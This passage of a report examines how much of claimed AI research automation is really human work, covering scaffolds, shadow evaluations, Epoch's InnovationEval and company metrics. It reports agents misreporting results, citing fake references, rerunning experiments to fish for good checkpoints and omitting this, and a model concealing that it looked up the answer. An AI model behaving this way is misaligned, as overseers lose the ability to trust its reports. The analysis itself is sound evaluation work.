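Measured in points, Kimi K3's gap is less than a quarter of Inkling's, but its odds change almost as much. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the Opus models, the effect shrank by both measures. The two largest changes in odds come from 2026 models on tasks they had not mastered. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

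Starace's experiment is the most direct test of the question, because it includes three models of increasing ability from the same family. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. They did on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Claude Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold as much as the weakest. The gap on the harder questions also varied between models from other companies, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

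As models improve, scaffolds tend to matter less on tasks the models can nearly always do, but they can still matter a lot on difficult ones. There is little evidence from actual AI research. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports similar overall performance with Claude Code and Codex on real research tasks, but each ran a different model, so a better scaffold could have made up for a worse model, or the reverse.

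Elaborate scaffolds seem to be losing some of their advantage. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, using the same tools and amount of computing. Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The best design still depended on the task. Teams did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis and up to 70 per cent worse on step-by-step planning.

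A specialised scaffold that helps one model can also lower a later model's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 per cent on an earlier version of CORE-Bench with the specialised CORE-Agent and 35.6 per cent with a general scaffold. By 2026, GPT-5.4 was scoring more than 40 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex.

Good scaffolds may be getting easier to write. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, with Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python called mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while the far more complex OpenHands scored 77.6 per cent. If short scaffolds do as well on research tasks, writing one could take very little human work, even where the model would score much lower without it.

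## Tests that control what humans supply

Swapping models and scaffolds can show how much each contributes to a result, but people supply the question, make corrections and select outputs in every combination. Researchers can control for human input by fixing it before a run or by recording all of it. The best-known claims of autonomous research rely instead on acceptance by peer reviewers.

### Why acceptance is weak evidence

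Peer reviewers judge a paper's quality, but they usually can't see who chose its question or how many other papers the same system wrote. Acceptance therefore doesn't show that an AI worked alone, even if the reviewers judged the paper's quality correctly.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS experiments, about half of the variation in scores was subjective. Two committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Automatic matching often sends papers to reviewers who don't know the subject well, and NeurIPS does not ask reviewers to verify every line.

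This inconsistency favours developers who submit many papers. If both committees accept the same number of papers, these rounded figures imply that each accepts about 17 per cent of the papers the other rejects. Ten independent submissions of that quality would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, which the developer could announce without mentioning the rejections. AI-written papers may be worse than the average paper NeurIPS rejects, but a developer can make up for that by submitting more.

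### Checking papers against their code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, an experiment at Cornell University with no hidden failures, because the researchers assessed every paper their agents wrote. They gave three coding agents the name of a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and short, published guidelines for each stage of the work. The guidelines include instructions to read the newest papers first and to search for the problem as well as the method when checking whether an idea is new. Each agent worked on each of 13 fields three times, which produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

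The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored every paper from its text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers, with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers went through each paper and its files to check whether the reported numbers matched the output and whether the references existed.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
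| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support a conclusion | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work that departs from the plan or the paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on text alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as human submissions to ICLR, which averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. When the scoring also covered the code and logs, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues found that about 44 of the 117 papers (38 per cent) reported results or settings that did not match the files. Some of Kimi Code's papers gave results for baselines it had never run. The researchers concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a leading conference.

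The reviewers and their instructions also changed, so the fall in scores can't be attributed only to what the code revealed. A better comparison would use the same reviewer with and without the files. The manual checks are stronger evidence because a reported number either matches the output or doesn't. The rates vary so much between the three agents that we can infer little from them about AI-written papers in general, and newer models have replaced all three.

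The results also give reason to be cautious about automatic reviewers. The Stanford reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. The comparison is a little unfair because the human scores helped to decide which papers ICLR accepted. But given the spread in its scores, the Stanford reviewer would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60 per cent of the time.

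Software may take over some of the manual checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which uses a paper's claims to find the relevant code, runs the code and collects evidence of any mismatch. This could greatly reduce the human work per paper, but it would not show whether accurately reported experiments answer the paper's question well.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues use *shadow evaluations*, in which an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper on it. Because the original is unpublished, the agent can't find its answer online or remember it from training. The original authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

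The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" question was whether a model's stable habits can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights. The "TabPFN" question concerned models that make predictions from tables. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers for that data.

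| Input | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Question | A description and background from the original authors |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning |
| Scaffold | OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, with general instructions on doing research |
| Resources | Six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for GPUs, a virtual machine and the open web |
| Feedback during the run | None from people on the research; the agents could consult AI reviewers |
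| Selection | None between the final runs; the authors graded one paper from each |

To prepare, the team had done two pilot runs without reasoning, but the resulting papers were too weak to send to the authors. It then revised the scaffold, for example by adding a rule about how long to explore before writing. These changes were one-off input because they were not specific to either question.

People intervened in three ways during the final runs, none of which supplied a scientific idea. They patched a software fault that kept crashing the agent. They extended the deadline by 24 hours after both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a weak reject. They also asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

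The questions themselves also supplied human input. The TabPFN description lists four features of these models that a detector could use and describes a detector that ignores them as "leaving signal on the table", although Kirgis and colleagues report that the original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, and none worked well. The author who reviewed its paper wrote that the same signals had failed in his own experience. The description may therefore have steered the agent towards a difficult route, although other ways of using those features might have worked.

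### Engineering without judgement

The authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The only fault a human had to repair was the one in OpenClaw.

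The agents also reported their results honestly, although in five cases a subagent, a helper that the main agent started, invented or misreported a result. The main agent caught all five before the final draft. People had specifically told it to check its helpers' work, so its success depended partly on human instruction.

The agents failed at deciding what to try and when to give up. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. It then concluded that signals from inside the model could not help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by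 example" fallacy.

More feedback would probably not have helped. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer, which was the most lenient, and finished with more than half their model credits unused. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

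The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This time the scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset whose contents had changed over time or between settings, which was an improvement on the first agent's mostly synthetic data. Kirgis and colleagues still judged that its experiments were too small and that it had made no new contribution. The agent spent most of its money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

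### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a tiny sample. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail both tests a quarter of the time, and no successes in two attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 84 per cent. The repeat adds less than a third paper would, because it used one of the same questions. The logs are stronger evidence than the count, because they show similar mistakes in every run and neither paper came close to passing.

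The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. The Personas reviewer complained in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but an agent could miss that point and still answer the question well. The reviewer's main criticisms, such as the hand-picked traits and the unclear writing, don't depend on preferring the original approach. The agent's own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, made both of these criticisms too.

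The people who ran the study also had a stake in the answer. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is imminent. They recruited collaborators with other views and want future core teams to include people who disagree with them.

A stronger scaffold might have changed the result. Before the runs, three of the twelve collaborators thought a better scaffold could fix a failure to meet even a moderate standard, and eight thought it might. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the result, but it changed both the model and the scaffold, so their effects can't be separated. It also received less engineering work than the main runs. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay suggested that budgeting time and deciding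 when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

The experiment also lacks a human comparison. The agents had six days, whereas the original authors had months. Judging by the grades, the agents fell short of a conference paper, but a good graduate student with six days and the same question might have too. If students wrote some of the papers and the graders did not know which, the same experiment would provide a human baseline and control for the graders' possible bias against AI.

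### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used scores instead of graders to compare agents with a human discovery. In its test, InnovationEval, an agent must invent a training method that works as well as a recently published one it has not seen. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

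*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access. Epoch chose the topic, the starting method and the measures of success, as people do for metric-driven systems such as AlphaEvolve. The agents had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

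The result is the share of the gap between the existing method and SDPO that the agent closes, similar to the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would have closed 15 per cent of the gap.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent. But its method made training much slower, and Sol also raised its score by rerunning almost identical experiments. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the method itself, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

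People have to check work such as the reruns. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Suppose that, in the example above, chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of about one point. The best of ten runs of a useless method would then score about 1.5 points too high on average, which would look like 15 per cent of SDPO's gain.

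The test may understate what AI can do. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, and the test leaves out the human projects that used as much computing and found nothing. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours. Kirgis and colleagues write that they could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch's test, they may partly explain Fable 5's failure there.

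### Adding human knowledge in doses

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch tested two of them and also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. Together with the original runs, these tests show what happens as an agent receives more of the human answer.

| What the model knew about SDPO | Model | Result |
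|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of the gain |
| Nothing | Fable 5 | No improvement |
| Probably remembered the paper | GPT-6 Astra | Did better with a partial copy of SDPO, but did not match it |
| Probably remembered the paper | Fable 5.1 | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it after several failed experiments |
| Had the paper's text | Fable 5 | Still did not match SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra searched for "SDPO" in the starting code but did not mention it in its write-up. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory. A reader who saw only the score and the write-up would have credited Astra with inventing the method. But Astra was also a newer model than Sol, so the difference between their scores can't show exactly how much memory contributed.

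The two Fable 5 runs are easier to compare because they used the same model. When Fable 5 had the paper, it didn't need to discover the idea, so its remaining shortfall must have come from carrying the idea out. This complicates the results of the shadow evaluations, in which the agents handled all the engineering. Apparently it is easier to get an experiment to run without errors than to get a delicate training method to perform as well as it did for its inventors.

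A fuller version of this test would give one model several levels of help, with many runs at each. Suppose the model achieves 10 per cent of the gain without help, 50 per cent with a one-sentence description of the idea and 70 per cent with the full paper. The sentence would then add 40 percentage points and the paper's details another 20, while the model would still miss the remaining 30 even with the full paper. An auditor could use such figures to estimate how much a hint contributed to a real project, where people rarely record their hints and almost never test what would have happened without them.

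### Fixing the amount of human work

Researchers can also keep people in the experiment and give everyone the same amount of time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a language model training script. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

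Random assignment matters because better researchers might otherwise choose the better model. Both models had human help, so the speed-up from one to the other doesn't measure autonomy. The task also had a clear score, so participants needed much less of the judgement that the shadow evaluations tested. To find out what the human hours contributed, a tester would compare these runs with runs where the agent works on the same script alone.

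### Do newer models overturn the results?

Some of the evidence behind the shadow evaluations is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues supported their explanation of the agents' failures with a finding that leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even when they could write down what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten games. Current agents may therefore have less trouble learning from failed attempts, although feedback is much clearer in a game than in research.

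Models still fall short in tests of broader work. In October, Epoch gave models some of its own staff's tasks, including planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, even those two newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks also include graphic design, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI research.

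FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, is closer to the subject of this report. Agents get 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs, and must develop their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported in November 2026 that all five models tested fell below the target. The significance of this result depends on how hard the target would be for a person with the same 12 hours.

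Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly. They can't give the Personas question to each new model, because the original paper is now public and a model could look it up or remember it. New questions may be easier or harder, which would make scores from different years hard to compare. Running an older model alongside the newest one on each new question would show whether agents had improved or the questions had become easier.

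## Effects on estimates of research automation

Forecasters use tests, published papers and company reports to estimate how much of AI research AI can do. If people did some of the work credited to AI, the estimate is too high, and even a small amount of unreported human work can cause a large error in the forecast.

### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and an AI takes over a share f of that work and does it instantly. People still have to do the rest, so the project can speed up by a factor of at most

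1 / (1 − f)

If an AI does 95 per cent of the work on a 100-hour project, people do the other 5 hours and the project can go at most 20 times as fast. If an audit then finds another 15 hours of human work on templates, steering and selection, the AI's share falls to 80 per cent and the limit falls to 5 times. Had the claimed share been 50 per cent, the same 15 hours would cut it to 35 per cent and lower the limit only from 2 times to about 1.5. Claims of nearly complete automation therefore need the closest audit.

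Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. For example, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models, reports that human review of the company's code became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

Checking is partly new work that the AI creates, so it has to be added to the formula. If people spend k hours checking a candidate for each hour of work it replaces, and check s candidates for each one they keep, the limit becomes

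1 / (1 − f + s × k × f)

The table uses an illustrative k of 0.05, or three minutes of checking per hour of work.

| Candidates checked per result | AI does 80% | AI does 95% | AI does 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| One | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |
| Four | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |

An AI that did all the original work would make research only 5 times faster if people had to read four candidates for each result. Checking may also continue after publication. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

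The AI's share of the work can also rise without saving anyone time. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents it as work that people would not otherwise have done. Suppose a team has 100 hours of necessary work, and AI does 60 of those hours plus 300 hours of optional tidying. AI now does 360 of 400 hours, or 90 per cent, which suggests a speed-up limit of 10 times. But people still spend 40 hours on the necessary work, so the limit for that work is 2.5 times.

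### Errors of level and errors of trend

Many forecasts extend a trend in time horizons. For example, if the measured horizon is 2 hours and doubles every 4 months, it will reach 128 hours, about three working weeks, after six doublings, or 24 months. The doubling time is close to the one Anthropic quotes for recent models, but the other inputs in this example, including the amounts of human help, are illustrative.

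First, suppose that human help has always doubled the measured horizon. The AI alone can only handle 1-hour tasks, so it needs seven doublings and reaches the target in 28 months. This is an error of level: every point on the curve is too high by the same factor, but the slope is right. If help multiplies the horizon by h and the doubling time is d, the forecast is too early by

d × log₂ h

Even help that multiplied the horizon by eight would shift the date by only a year.

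Estimates of the trend are wrong when people help each new system more than the last. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months and this growing help accounts for a quarter of each doubling. Over 4 months, better AI multiplies the horizon by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, and extra help by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If people then keep helping but stop increasing their help, the horizon grows by only three-quarters of a doubling every 4 months, so it doubles about every 5.3 months and six doublings take 32 months.

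The two errors can occur together. If human help had grown at this rate for two years, it would account for one and a half doublings of today's horizon, and the AI alone could manage tasks of only about 42 minutes.

| What happens to human help | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 128 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing at the same rate | 2 hours | 4 months | 24 months |
| It stays at today's level | 2 hours | 5.3 months | 32 months |
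| It stops | 42 minutes | 5.3 months | 40 months |

Only the last row forecasts what the AI can do alone, though the first row may be a good forecast of what people and AI can do together.

Which error matters more depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Constant help that doubles the horizon makes any forecast 4 months too early, whereas the trend error in this example adds 1.3 months for every doubling the forecast covers. The trend error becomes larger after three doublings, which take a year on the measured trend. If constant help multiplied the horizon by eight, the trend error would become larger after nine doublings, or three years.

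Testers can remove the trend error by giving old and new models the same help on the same tasks, even if they don't know how much that help improves the results. METR runs its time-horizon tests without a person steering the model, so a quarter is probably too high for its curve. Help that increases over time is more likely to distort a series of company demonstrations or records of everyday use.

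### OpenAI's evidence

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still define the tasks and direct the work. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

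According to the company's November figures, agents completed without human intervention 46 per cent of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over the period. As The Rundown AI points out, the improvement could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30 to 47 per cent without the agents getting better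 at either.

Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August. An auditor could check by recalculating October's success rate with March's mix of tasks.

The September report used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the classifier can judge 60 of 100 tasks and rates 28 of them successful. The reported rate would be 47 per cent, but the true rate over all 100 tasks could be between 28 and 68 per cent. The number of excluded tasks therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy.

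The September and November reports also define success differently, so forecasters cannot directly compare their success rates. In the September report, an agent could succeed with human help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If agents succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks and half of those successes needed help, the unaided rate would be 20 per cent.

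A task that an AI completes unaided still takes some human time, because someone has to describe it and check the result. Suppose researchers delegate 100 three-hour tasks, spend half an hour describing and checking each one, and redo every failed task themselves.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 23% | 46% |
| Hours spent describing and checking | 50 | 50 |
| Hours spent redoing failed tasks | 231 | 162 |
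| Hours saved, out of 300 | 19 | 88 |
| Speed-up | 1.07 | 1.42 |

The success rate doubles, but the time saved more than quadruples, because describing and checking used up most of the savings in March. Ignoring this human work would overstate the speed-up in both months and understate how fast the time saved grew. The savings would be larger if researchers could reuse parts of the failed attempts.

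OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. If running time counted as work, agents would have done about 85 per cent of the total in October, which implies a limit of nearly 7 times. But an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds to its running time without advancing the research.

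Researchers' judgements suggest a much smaller effect. The median respondent in OpenAI's survey of 101 people said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If larger teams are less efficient per person, the implied speed-up is smaller.

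The company's interviews show which human contributions a count of completed tasks might miss. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first main stage of training. This suggests that people's share of the ideas may be falling, though "helped" doesn't specify how much the agent contributed.

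### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. If AI did 80 per cent of research work, the speedup would be limited to 5 times, but writing code is only part of that work. Engineers were also merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was 4 times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

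The company also measures how often Claude succeeds in coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Employees chose the tasks, and another copy of Claude judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded. A session that needed corrections didn't count as a success, which makes this standard stricter than OpenAI's September one.

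A lenient judge would make the rate too high but wouldn't affect the trend if it was equally lenient throughout. If Anthropic changed the judge, or if newer models write reports that the judge finds more convincing, the trend could be wrong too. An auditor could have engineers rate a random sample of sessions from each month and compare their ratings with the judge's.

One of Anthropic's experiments is more reliable as evidence of how models are improving than of how well they perform relative to researchers. The company identified 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models to suggest a next step from the same point. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and that of the later Claude Mythos Preview 64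 per cent of the time.

Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when researchers chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The 64 and 20 per cent figures imply that the model would lose more often than it won if researchers made strong choices more than about a third of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is easier to interpret, since both models were tested on the same moments.

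Anthropic's research automation index covers a wider range of work. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude judge rated the AI's role. The result depends heavily on which level of AI involvement counts as automation.

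| What counts as automated | Share of work in August | Implied limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does everything without people | 0% | None (1 times) |
| AI leads, or does everything | 26% | 1.4 times |
| AI collaborates, leads or does everything | Over 90% | Over 10 times |

AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share of work that AI leads was under 1 per cent in February, so it grew extremely fast. But this kind of threshold can exaggerate a trend. If AI went from doing 45 per cent of every task to 55 per cent, the share of tasks it led could jump from zero to 100 per cent, even though people would save only a little more time.

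Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by measuring the pace of progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on benchmarks of well-specified tasks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

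Faster progress can also come from more staff or computing power. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and its view that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. On those figures, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Under the simple formula, AI would then be doing 42 per cent of the work, about half its share of the merged code. Checking and other human work could explain part of the difference, as could the time experiments spend running on computers.

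Outsiders can't verify the 80 per cent. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Publishing the estimate with its range would have given readers much more information than saying only that it was below two.

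### When the scaffold should count

An audit can also subtract too much. A forecaster estimating what an AI company can do should include its general software scaffold, because the company will use it. People build the scaffold once, so an estimate of automation should count it with the model, but should exclude the steering and selection that people do for each result.

Newer models may also take over work that scaffolds and people used to do, such as planning experiments or checking for errors, in which case the measured trend understates the models' own progress. For example, human help might multiply the horizon by four at the start of a two-year period and add nothing by the end. If the measured horizon doubled six times over that period, the models' own horizon doubled eight times, or once every 3 months instead of every 4.

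Testing models with weak scaffolds makes forecasts of research automation too late. In an account of early scientific work with GPT-5, OpenAI warned that the model could be "sensitive to scaffolding and warm-up problems". If a poor scaffold halves the measured horizon, the forecast is late by one doubling time. An outdated scaffold can cause a larger underestimate, as CORE-Agent did for GPT-5.4. METR's comparison suggests that good general-purpose scaffolds avoid most of this problem, at least on METR's tasks.

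Tests can also lack tasks hard enough to measure a model's full ability. Anthropic notes that METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what METR could measure. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described AI R&D capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. A forecaster who mistakes a test's limit for the model's limit will wrongly conclude that progress has slowed.

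Anthropic argues more broadly against giving too much weight to the human role. It thinks most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. Even if models never learn to choose good research directions, people could concentrate on that small part of the work and steer far more research than before. If choosing directions took 5 per cent of the work, they could steer at most 20 times as much. However, they would also need to trust the other 95 per cent without much checking, and Anthropic's own review bottleneck suggests that they can't yet.

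Whether forecasts of research automation are too early or too late depends largely on the kind of evidence they use. Demonstrations with selected results or unrecorded human steering tend to make forecasts too early. Fixed tests without human help tend to make them too late if the scaffold is weak or the tasks are too easy, though the clear goals and scores in such tests push forecasts earlier. Company usage data could bias forecasts in either direction, so a forecaster needs both the unaided success rate and the human hours spent on each result.

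### Measures that would reveal the human work

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from information about the organisation, such as spending and headcount. These five would do most to expose hidden human labour:

| Metric | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
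|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | How much human help improves the result | Tasks outside the experiment |
| How researchers divide their time | Hours spent prompting, reviewing and debugging | Thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI output, grouped by how much people reviewed it | Whether the output is sound without review | Defects that nobody finds |
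| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Who proposed the options and who chose | Influence that staff forget or understate |
| Actions that AI may take with and without approval | Where people have to step in | How long each approval takes |

The first metric could measure how much an hour of human help adds. Suppose AI alone completes 46 of 100 three-hour tasks, and a person who spends half an hour on each raises the total to 86. Those 50 hours of help produce 40 more successes, or one for every 1.25 hours. That is less than half the three hours needed to do each task by hand, but the AI would still be far from autonomous.

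Time records come closest to measuring the human hours in the speed-up formula, because they cover both the work that AI hasn't taken over and the checking. The company would also have to count results, because researchers who save ten hours on one project will probably spend them on another. Their total hours then won't fall, even if each result takes much less human time.

Some of the other metrics are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect that headcount could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. Computing's share of research spending could rise because AI is replacing people, or because the company is training larger models. None of the 14 metrics counts discarded outputs, so an auditor should add the selection ratio and the hours people spent choosing which outputs to keep.

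Companies have begun to publish some of this information. OpenAI's November report has a section on how researchers allocate their time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 conversation logs a week and that human reviewers read about 50 of them. That monitoring looks for dangerous actions, so the small number of human reviews doesn't show how much time researchers spend checking whether Claude's experiments are right.

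Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics only with auditors or key government officials. The outside evaluators could then compare time records with finished results, even if Anthropic published neither.

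## Effects on forecasts of takeoff speed

AI research can speed itself up, because better AI does more of the research and the research produces better AI. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Forecasts of takeoff speed depend on which effect is stronger, and a forecaster who overestimates AI's share of the research will overestimate the first effect.

### The feedback loop in two equations

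Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. A simple growth model is

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^k

R = H^(1 − f) × A^f

R is the research input, which combines a fixed amount of human labour, H, with AI labour, which is proportional to A. The exponent f is the weight of AI labour in research. A higher k means that extra research input speeds up progress more, and a higher b means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Substituting R into the first equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

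(dA/dt) / A = H^(k(1 − f)) × A^(fk − b)

Since H is fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises only if fk is greater than b, or

f × k/b > 1

Each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(fk) through extra AI labour and divides it by 2^b because the next improvements are harder to find.

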